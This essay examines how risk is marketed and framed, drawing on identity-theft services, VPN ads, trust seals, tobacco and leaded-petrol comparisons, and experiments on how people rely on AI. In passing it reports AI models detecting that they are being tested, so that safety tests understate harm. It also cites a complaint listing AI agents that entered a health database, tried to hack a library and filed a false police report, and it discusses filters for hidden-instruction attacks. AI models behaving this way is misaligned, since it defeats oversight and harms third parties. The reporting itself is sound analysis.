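LifeLock, an American company that sold protection against identity theft for $10 a month, used both fear and reassurance in its marketing. It warned people that they were at heightened risk without information to justify the warning, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office in *Company agrees to pay $11 million for consumers*. To reassure them, LifeLock displayed its chief executive's Social Security number on the side of a truck. One advertisement said the service protected against identity theft "ever happening to you. Guaranteed."

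The service placed fraud alerts on customers' credit files. These alerts tell lenders to take reasonable steps to verify an applicant's identity before opening a new account. The FTC pointed out that new-account fraud made up only 17% of identity theft, and the alerts did nothing about the misuse of existing accounts, which was the most common kind. The alerts could fail even for new accounts, and someone reportedly used the chief executive's published number to take out a $500 loan.

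In March 2010 LifeLock agreed to pay $11 million to the FTC and $1 million to 35 states, to stop making such claims and to have an outsider assess its data security every two years. The FTC later sent refund cheques to 957,928 customers. Even the whole $11 million would have come to an average of about $11.50 each, little more than one month's fee.

The settlement doesn't seem to have worked well. In 2015 LifeLock paid $100 million to settle charges that it had broken the 2010 order. The FTC (2015) alleged that for about a year and a half the company had failed to keep a proper security programme, while claiming in its advertising to use the same high-level safeguards as financial institutions. LifeLock settled both cases, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

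### What VPN advertisements leave behind

Companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs) pay YouTubers to recommend them. A VPN encrypts traffic between the user's device and the VPN company's server, so the internet provider or a stranger on the same wireless network cannot see which sites the user visits. The VPN company may be able to see them, so the user has to trust it instead.

Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, in *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube*, took a random sample of about 1.4% of YouTube's videos and analysed 243 that contained VPN advertisements. The YouTuber talked about threats in 151 of them. The YouTuber described the protection in absolute terms, such as complete anonymity, in 154, and as only an improvement in 26. One said that users of NordVPN would never "have to worry about anything on the internet again", but a VPN won't help someone who types a card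 number into a fake shop.

A later study, *As Advertised?* (Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), compared the beliefs of 217 Americans with their YouTube histories, which contained an average of 82 videos with VPN advertisements. Those who had seen more of this advertising agreed more strongly with alarming statements, such as that hackers can easily steal their passwords. But the researchers found no significant link between exposure and beliefs, true or misleading, about what a VPN does.

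The advertisements may therefore teach people to be afraid without teaching them what the product does. The study can't distinguish this from the possibility that VPN companies sponsor YouTubers whose viewers were already worried.

People who buy VPNs often don't understand them. *All of them claim to be the best* (Ramesh, Vyas and Ensafi, 2022) surveyed 1,252 American users and found that 39.9% wrongly believed their internet provider could still see which sites they visited through a VPN. More than half had used recommendation websites to choose a VPN, and almost 94% of those thought the sites trustworthy. The researchers also interviewed nine VPN companies, which described paid positions in the rankings and auctions for first place. Review sites were also the most common source for the small British firms in the Ipsos survey, though that doesn't show that sites for business software hold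 auctions.

### A seal that bad websites wanted more

Some buyers look for a certificate to decide whether to trust a product. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. The FTC had endorsed such private schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal indicated that a site was trustworthy. He used data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited each site, signed up with a new email address, counted the resulting junk mail, and checked downloads for spyware.

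| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the seal, whereas a useful seal would be more common on trustworthy sites. The pattern remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

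His explanation is that a seal attracts bad sites when it is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and earned a fee only when it approved a site. It had reportedly withdrawn two certificates in ten years. Since January 2003 it had received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The seal could survive because some visitors learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and the share of its sites that were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 by January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison.

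TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that its certification process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed, and that every site it approved had to make changes first. TRUSTe could also object that its rules covered privacy policies, not junk mail or spyware, although Edelman argues that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good behaviour. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Nearly 95% of the sites with a seal passed the tests, so a visitor who trusted the seal would usually have been fine.

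TRUSTe's defence looked weaker in 2014, when the FTC alleged that the company had skipped its promised yearly re-checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

### What improved the market

Stricter certification may have helped a little. BBBOnLine, a rival seal, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and checked them in more detail. In Edelman's data, three of its 287 sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. At the 2.5% rate for other sites there would have been about seven, and a difference of four sites could be luck. The difference also disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. The checks were slow, few sites applied, and the programme closed to new applicants.

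Independent testing is better at exposing false claims than at showing which products work. Ramesh and colleagues cite an investigation of 2,269 VPN servers, which found that at least a third were definitely not in the advertised country and another third probably weren't. Any competent outsider can check where a server is, but it is harder to test whether a product stops attackers, because attackers can adapt to it.

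Rules that require a particular safeguard have the same weakness. Late in 2004 American banking regulators began to require two-factor security, which asks customers for a second proof of identity besides a password. Grigg reports that within a year, before the banks had agreed on how to implement it, attackers had found a way round it by taking over the customer's browser. A safeguard that some attackers can evade may still stop many others, but Grigg gives no figures on this.

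In 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb told a conference that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data", according to Florêncio and Herley. Although insurers had reason to judge security well, since they pay when it fails, and covered enough firms to compare those with a product and those without it, an insurer that demanded a particular product at that time was probably following best practices like everyone else.

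Breach-reporting laws start to supply the missing data. California required companies that lost people's identity information to tell them. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a major breach, its share price fell, and a wave of other companies made similar admissions within a month. Grigg suspects that such breaches had always happened and companies had hushed them up. The law revealed more breaches, but his account doesn't show that it prevented any. By his own theory it might encourage herding, because publicity makes blame more damaging and a standard set of products is the safest defence against blame.

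### Selling AI governance and security

Firms now use the same pitch of fear followed by reassurance for AI. EY's 2025 survey, for example, reported an average AI-related loss of $4.4 million per company and then advised companies to strengthen governance.

Some of Florêncio and Herley's criticisms don't apply to EY's figure. Because 99% of the companies reported a loss, the average doesn't depend on a handful of victims. One executive who overstated a loss by $100 million would raise it by only about $100,000. EY gave no median in its published summary, but 64% of companies lost more than $1 million, so the median must be above that. The larger problem is that executives had to estimate these losses themselves, and there is no invoice for a loss from a biased output or a missed sustainability goal. Even an accurate loss figure wouldn't show how much of the loss EY's controls would prevent.

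Vendors of AI security tools face Grigg's burglar problem. Suppose one offers the accountancy practice a filter that looks for hidden instructions in clients' documents, and says it blocks 99% of known attacks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 documents has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who studies the filter could do better. The partners should ask whether the vendor has paid outsiders to try to defeat it, how many attempts they had, and whether they knew how the filter worked.

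If a vendor shows buyers a certificate, Edelman's study suggests asking the certifier who pays it, how many applicants it rejects, and how many certificates it has withdrawn.

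## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Critics often accuse AI companies of behaving like cigarette makers. Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!* that AI companies are already knowingly misleading buyers, as companies in other industries have done many times. But the best evidence for the comparison concerns how AI companies deal with governments, and very little of it covers what they tell customers.

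### What 100 news articles can show

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. They listed 27 ways to gain this kind of influence, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and playing down harm. Two researchers then separately read each article and noted which of the 27 it described and any arguments companies or officials gave to justify them.

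To choose 75 of the 100 articles, the team searched Google News for stories about AI policy around four events: the British AI summit and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the South Korean summit in 2024 and the French one in 2025. From 24,629 results they kept only stories from Reuters, which an analysis of news sites had rated the most reliable, then narrowed those to 181 and sampled 75. They drew the other 25 at random from a pool of articles about capture that researchers had shared in a private forum. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coverage of the four events, which makes the selection sound more systematic than it was.

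The team found 249 instances of the 27 patterns, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15, and appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an "AI race". The forum articles raised some totals considerably. Lobbying appeared in 40% of them but only 3% of the Reuters articles.

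Coding the articles was hard. The two readers recorded exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same patterns for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped whatever they couldn't settle. For example, one reader had counted a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on a government, and they removed it. The procedure is reasonable, but another pair could easily have ended up with different totals.

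The resemblance to tobacco also comes partly from the method, because the team based its list on earlier research into tobacco, oil and drug companies. The researchers didn't test the list on an industry that few people consider dangerous, such as restaurants, whose owners also complain about red tape and are sometimes right. Birhane and colleagues say that their results can't establish any effect on regulation. News stories also can't show whether an executive who warns that a rule will stifle innovation believes it.

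The study is about policy, so it doesn't show how vendors talk to buyers such as the accountancy practice, but the arguments overlap. The risk-of-inaction frame appears both when a minister hears that the country will lose the AI race and when a shop owner hears that competitors already use AI.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the wording of the smoking and AI debates. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a Californian AI bill for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The two sound alike, but the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody in 2024 had similar evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe.

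Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that rules requiring companies to test and disclose would produce the missing evidence, so opposing those rules for lack of evidence helps keep it missing. The same thing happened with leaded petrol after 1926, when only the industry paid for research.

### Amodei's warning and its critics

Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook* reports that in November 2025 Dario Amodei urged AI companies to be open about the risks of their technology. He warned that they could otherwise repeat the conduct of cigarette and opioid makers, which did not adequately disclose their products' harms.

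According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, some people in Silicon Valley accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He replied that anyone could verify some of his claims now and that others would depend on the future. A month earlier, Albergotti (2025) had considered David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and concluded that Amodei wasn't faking his concern.

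When the dispute resumed in August 2026, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Readers can check this claim against the rules, although they cannot check his motives.

Other critics thought AI companies were doing too little. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen condemned the industry for warning of AI cyberattacks after blocking regulation. This criticism exposes a weakness in Amodei's comparison, which focuses mainly on tobacco companies' silence about risk. American cigarette makers have had to print a health warning on their packs since 1966, and according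 to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they lobbied to keep it to a single line. They accepted this limited admission of risk and kept selling cigarettes.

### Seven points of comparison

The table compares AI with the three older cases. The AI column covers several very different risks, so its entries are often split.

| | Leaded petrol | Tobacco | Security products | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
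| What sellers knew | That making the additive could kill, and that others worked | From the 1950s, that smoking probably caused cancer | Often not whether the product worked | Their error rates, if they measured them, but not the odds of catastrophe |
| Who paid for research | Industry, almost alone, for about 40 years | Industry and independent scientists | Vendors, research firms and governments | Industry for much of it, though outsiders test products too |
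| How soon harm appears | Over years, often with no diagnosis | After decades | At a break-in, if anyone notices | Within weeks for a wrong letter, unknown for catastrophe |
| Whether buyers can test it | No | No | Rarely | Yes for accuracy, hardly for security |
| Whether sellers admit the risk | They denied it | They denied it for decades | Some exaggerate both the threat and the protection | Some warn of catastrophe but say less about ordinary errors |
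| Who bears the harm | Factory workers, then everyone | Mostly smokers, and people near them | The buyer and its customers | The buyer and its clients, and sometimes strangers |
| How large the benefits are | Better engines, which other additives could also have given | Small | Real if the product works | Already large for some users |

Industry money reaches a good deal of AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that lenient disclosure rules let technology companies steer academic work. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Google's internal reviewers demanded changes to at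 least three AI papers to avoid portraying its technology negatively. Ethyl had a similar veto over the US Bureau of Mines.

However, Ethyl's scientists were almost the only ones studying the subject, whereas anyone with a subscription can test an AI product, as the Stanford team did with legal research tools. Outsiders have a harder time studying how months of use affect people, because the companies hold the usage data.

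Errors in AI output also come to light much faster than cancer does. Suppose, for illustration, that the accountancy practice sends 100 letters a month, 5% contain a figure the AI made up, and clients query one in ten of those figures. The partners then have a 95% chance of hearing about at least one error within six months. A smoker in 1954 might have waited 20 years for a comparable signal. But if the vendor secretly kept client records it had promised to delete, the partners might never find out.

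AI can also harm people who never bought it. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five AI developers in California. Their complaint, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), lists incidents from that year in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam. The register includes the case of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged.

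### Secret files, useful products and public warnings

Nobody has found an AI company document comparable to the "Doubt is our product" memo or the other files behind the tobacco judgment. Without such documents, Guest's charge that AI companies knowingly mislead people is an inference about motive. *The California Report* uses the tobacco and oil cases to argue for independent checks on companies' claims, but says that AI companies' motives may be different.

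The lack of internal documents doesn't clear the AI companies either. ChatGPT is four years old, and four years after the Frank Statement the public hadn't seen the tobacco companies' files. Lawsuits could bring out AI companies' documents too. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that in June, when more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, Florida became the first state to sue the company.

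If secret files exist, they are unlikely to be about extinction, because insiders already discuss it openly. *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed. The new lawsuit also relies on the developers' public statements. Secret files about ordinary products seem more likely, such as LexisNexis's unpublished analysis of its hallucination rate.

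A second objection is that AI is useful and its faults are manageable, whereas cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. This is a good reason for the accountancy practice not to treat an AI assistant like a cigarette. An assistant that invents figures can still save time if someone catches the errors, and later versions may make fewer.

The objection works less well against the comparison with leaded petrol, which was also useful. The industry falsely claimed that drivers couldn't have the benefit without the lead. Buyers of AI can likewise ask whether they could have the benefit without a particular risk. If a vendor could easily measure its error rate or keep better logs, but says that a rule requiring this would stifle innovation, its argument resembles Midgley's. If the rule really would keep a good product off the market, the argument is closer to Kettering's more honest one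 about cost and scale.

The third objection is that AI companies warn the public, which cigarette makers fought for decades to avoid. The clearest example is Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document describing the company to potential shareholders. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which also develops AI.

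A long list of risks isn't necessarily frank, since the law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. In the word counts that Mills (2026) gives in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic ranks first with 69,800 and the quantum computing company Quantinuum ranks second with 50,400, though few people expect quantum computers to end humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot".

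The intended readers are also investors rather than customers. Chakravorti found that Anthropic described harms as potential costs to itself, mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of workers' skills. Those two risks matter more to the partners in the accountancy practice than extinction does, because the partners can do something about them. A company can therefore be candid about extinction and still leave its customers poorly informed about risks they can act on.

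### Which precedent fits which risk

Security products are the closest comparison for the risks a business takes on when it buys AI, such as hallucinations, data leaks and attacks through hidden instructions. In both markets, the seller may know little more than the buyer about how well the product works. The comparison is weakest for hallucinations, because a buyer can test for them.

"Light" cigarettes are also a useful comparison, although the rest of the tobacco story is not. An error rate measured on tidy sample documents can mislead a buyer as machine-measured tar readings misled smokers, and staff who trust the figure may check the output less. *The California Report* notes evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so developers' own safety tests may also understate the harm the models could do in use. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its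 ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline.

The comparison with tobacco fits compulsive use of consumer chatbots better than it fits any AI product an accountancy practice is likely to buy. The harm would build up in the user, and the company would hold the data that could reveal it. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks of AI, and that most proposals against social media addiction leave out AI services. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has driven users to suicide, but no court has yet established this. Even if some of these claims succeed, the comparison would apply to a pattern of use and not to the whole product, because many people get real help from chatbots.

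Leaded petrol is the closest comparison for harm to people who didn't choose the product. Drivers who bought Ethyl got better engine performance while everyone on the street breathed the lead, and a firm that runs an AI agent carelessly may likewise harm strangers. The 1925 argument over the burden of proof has also returned. *The California Report* quotes an international panel's description of the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be unnecessary but waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

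The comparison is weaker for catastrophic risk. Several AI developers publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas the makers of leaded petrol denied that their product was dangerous. Lead also harmed people gradually, so scientists could eventually measure it in their blood and governments could reverse course. An AI catastrophe might arrive without a long run of smaller, measurable harms, and none of the three older cases helps to estimate how likely that is.

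## How framing changes what individuals believe and choose

Reassurance matters to a business only if it changes what the people in it believe or do. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have measured how much wording alone can change people's choices. Later experiments tested how people respond to industry messages about risk, to advisers who admit a conflict of interest, and to AI tools with warnings.

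### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. The other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although it was the same one the first group had been offered.

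Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. A later version of their theory gives the value of saving x lives as x to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option wins. Counted in deaths, losing 400 people for certain hurts by about 195 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 hurts by about 186, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains.)

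The same paper has an example closer to a sales pitch. People were offered a vaccine that would cut their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. They liked it more when told it fully protected against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked in half of cases. The benefit was identical, but full protection against one strain seemed to eliminate a risk. LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise was similar because it covered one kind of error completely and did not cover others.

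Thinking harder doesn't seem to remove the effect. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people who gave conflicting answers to the two versions were typically puzzled, reread them, and still wanted to take the safe option in one and gamble in the other.

### How big the effect is, and whether professionals show it

The framing effect is real but smaller than the original experiment suggested. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project with 36 samples and 6,344 people. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original, and it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples.

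*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that resembled the disease problem. In these studies, 63% of people chose the certain option when the choices were framed as gains, and 41% did when they were framed as losses. This gap of 22 percentage points is smaller than the 50-point gap found in 1981. Selective publication of successful studies does not explain the gap, because the estimate rose when Kühberger and a colleague corrected for it.

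Other kinds of framing have much less effect. Messages that stress the benefits of an action persuade about as well as messages that stress the disadvantages of not taking it. In a meta-analysis of responses to food descriptions, favourable wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on what people intended to buy or eat (0.05). Surveys of how managers feel about an AI product could therefore exaggerate how much a slogan has changed their plans.

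The two descriptions in the disease problem are logically equivalent. So are "95% of letters are right" and "5% of letters are wrong", and a partner in the accountancy practice who hears the first figure can work out the second. An easy remedy for such pairs is to give both descriptions together. When a researcher described the certain option in the disease problem as both 200 people saved and 400 dead, the framing effect disappeared.

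The framing in most talk about AI risk is harder to undo, because the speaker chooses which facts to mention. Kühberger calls this emphasis framing. A consultant who talks about falling behind and a lawyer who talks about leaked client records may both be right, but neither statement can be reworded as the other. The percentages from the disease problem do not apply to emphasis framing.

Expertise protects people only partly from framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal among physicians and university staff as well as students. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, a review covering four occupations, reports evidence that gain and loss framing affects managers, but mixed evidence for doctors. Accountants also show framing effects, including those who do well on tests of careful reasoning. These findings come from individuals answering questions,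 whereas company decisions usually involve several people.

### Industry messages that make people less sure

The most relevant trials of industry reassurance concern products other than AI. *Manufacturing doubt* (2022), by Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, reports five randomised trials on the harms of fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks. Members of an online panel read a short paragraph about one risk. The paragraph came from an industry-sponsored organisation for 3,284 of them and from an independent body, such as a health charity or public agency, for 3,297. They then said whether they were certain that the product increased the risk, uncertain, or certain that it didn't.

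The industry paragraphs used what the researchers call alternative causation arguments, which draw attention to other causes of the same harm. SPECTRUM (2022), the research group behind the study, notes that readers didn't know who had written the paragraph. Any effect therefore came from the words, not the writer's reputation.

People who read an industry paragraph were more likely to be uncertain, or wrongly certain that there was no risk, than people who read an independent one (odds ratio 1.60). For example, if 20% of readers of the independent paragraph responded in one of these ways, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.60 would raise the odds to 0.40 for readers of the industry paragraph, which is about 29% of them.

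The 20% in the table below is an assumption, and the odds ratios come from the trial. The last column uses the researchers' confidence intervals, which are the ranges of effect that fit the data reasonably well.

| How much readers said they knew | Odds ratio | Unsure after the industry paragraph, if 20% are unsure after the independent one | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing or a little | 2.24 | 36% | 29% to 44% |
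| A moderate amount | 1.85 | 32% | 26% to 38% |
| A lot | 1.28 | 24% | 20% to 29% |
| Everyone | 1.60 | 29% | 24% to 33% |

People who knew least were affected most, which is a bad sign for non-experts who must decide about AI. But readers rated their own knowledge, and the groups probably differed in how many people were unsure to begin with.

The best criticism of the trial concerns the paragraphs it used. *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, prints several of the pairs and argues that many of the industry texts were true. One independent text read, "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." That is correct, but the grouping describes how strong the evidence is, not how large the danger is, so many readers would take it to mean that drinking is as risky as smoking. The industry text beside it named alcohol as one of several factors that make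 breast cancer more likely, such as age and family history.

Another industry text, from an Australian organisation, said there was confusion about how much alcohol a pregnant woman could safely drink, and then advised her not to drink any. A reader who was left unsure whether a small amount does harm had understood the text correctly.

Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018) answered this kind of objection in *The strategies of alcohol industry SAPROs*, during an earlier dispute about industry-funded alcohol charities. They argue that charities undermine the evidence that alcohol independently raises cancer risk when they mention that risk only alongside a range of other causes. The critic is right that a true list of causes isn't misinformation, and a woman deciding how much to drink may want to know that her age matters more. But the trial measured what people believed afterwards,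 and true statements can leave people less sure of a real risk.

Everyone in the trial read either an industry message or an independent one, so the difference may come partly from independent messages making people more certain, and not only from industry messages making them less certain. The trial also measured opinion straight after people read a single paragraph, so it can't show whether anyone drank more or whether the doubt lasted until the following week.

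A vendor could make the same kind of argument about AI. If the partners asked how often its assistant invents figures, the vendor might reply that accuracy depends on many things, including the quality of the client's documents and how clearly staff write their instructions. The reply would be true, but the partners still wouldn't know the error rate.

Warning people that an industry will try to persuade them can help them resist. Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Competing with big business*, played mock radio segments to 6,000 Australian adults about policies such as a tax on sugary drinks. Some segments warned that the industry would try to change listeners' minds, explained its motives and answered its arguments in advance. About two weeks later, 3,285 of the same people heard an industry spokesperson attack the policy. Those who had heard the warning maintained their support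 better than those who had heard only a short introduction to the problem. A segment with a mother's personal story also helped, but the longest segment, which combined the two, did not.

Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by then, and the researchers measured support for a policy, not purchases. Still, the result agrees with the experiment on ExxonMobil's advertising, where explaining misleading tactics worked better than a label.

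### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

The usual remedy for biased advice is to make the adviser disclose the bias. For example, a consultant might tell the accountancy practice that the vendor pays a commission. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In one experiment, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and some of the volunteers they advised learned this.

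Disclosure made the guessers worse off. They trusted the suggestion less and lowered their guesses, but advisers who disclosed their interest raised their suggestions by more than the guessers allowed for. To use invented figures, if an adviser adds $4 to a suggestion after disclosing the commission and the guesser takes off $2, the guesser ends up $2 further from the truth than before. The researchers suggest that advisers felt disclosure gave them licence to exaggerate, and that they also raised their suggestions to offset the discount they expected.

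Later experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest had mixed results. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms required advisers to put clients first.

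These experiments measured real choices, some of them for money, so they are stronger evidence than an opinion survey. But they were short games, mostly between strangers, whereas an accountant who recommends software to a client of ten years has a reputation to lose. The safest reading is that disclosure alone doesn't protect a buyer. After hearing about the commission, the partners in the accountancy practice would do better to end the meeting and decide the next day, once they have asked someone who doesn't earn a commission.

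### Who is speaking

Maani and colleagues removed the speaker's name, but buyers usually know who is speaking. Klein and colleagues tested whether knowing the speaker matters as part of their replication project. People agreed more with the remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing when they thought George Washington had said it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had. The effect was about half the size of the effect in the disease problem, and weaker outside the United States.

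How others describe an AI tool changes how people see it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI*, told some of their 310 participants that a mental health support chatbot had caring motives. Others heard that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. Those who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The ratings are opinions, and results for an emotional support chatbot may not apply to a tax assistant, but the experiment isolates the effect a salesperson's introduction can have before a customer uses the tool.

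Being told that AI produced something can also lower trust. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* that the label made readers rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. So some buyers start out too suspicious, and reassurance could make their beliefs more accurate.

### Warnings, labels and confident answers

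An advantage of experiments with AI tools over the alcohol and tobacco research is that researchers know which answers are wrong and can see whether people follow them.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

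A general warning is less useful because it applies equally to good and bad answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Each person answered alone, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of the parts the AI was less sure of, and advice that left the reader to work out the final answer. These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally didn't make them better at judging when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people grew more confident after making the wrong decision.

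Many chatbots display a disclaimer of this general kind, a notice that they can make mistakes. It is accurate and may protect the company, but it doesn't help a partner decide which of the day's thirty letters needs another look.

Explanations can reassure people without informing them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. People overestimated its accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The experiment did not test whether people acted on the answers.

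*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied more on an AI's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the AI also supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is a point in favour of vendors that advertise links to real documents, provided readers open them.

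The evidence on safety labels is weaker because it comes from what people said they would do. In a survey of 302 people, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*) found that a certification label raised respondents' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

None of these experiments shows how much a firm's staff cut back on checking after a vendor reassures them, the figure missing from the earlier example of the firm that catches 90% or 50% of its errors. The closest evidence comes from studies of people at work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked 319 people who used AI in their jobs about particular tasks. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. These answers are self-reports, and people may trust AI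 most on easy tasks that need little thought.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on each application, accepted the AI's choice more often, and were less accurate than recruiters with worse AI. Because the AIs really did differ in quality, the experiment doesn't show how exaggerated claims would have affected the recruiters. But it suggests that people can become less careful when a product is good most of the time, and AI tools have improved a great deal since 2022.

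## How framing changes what organisations do

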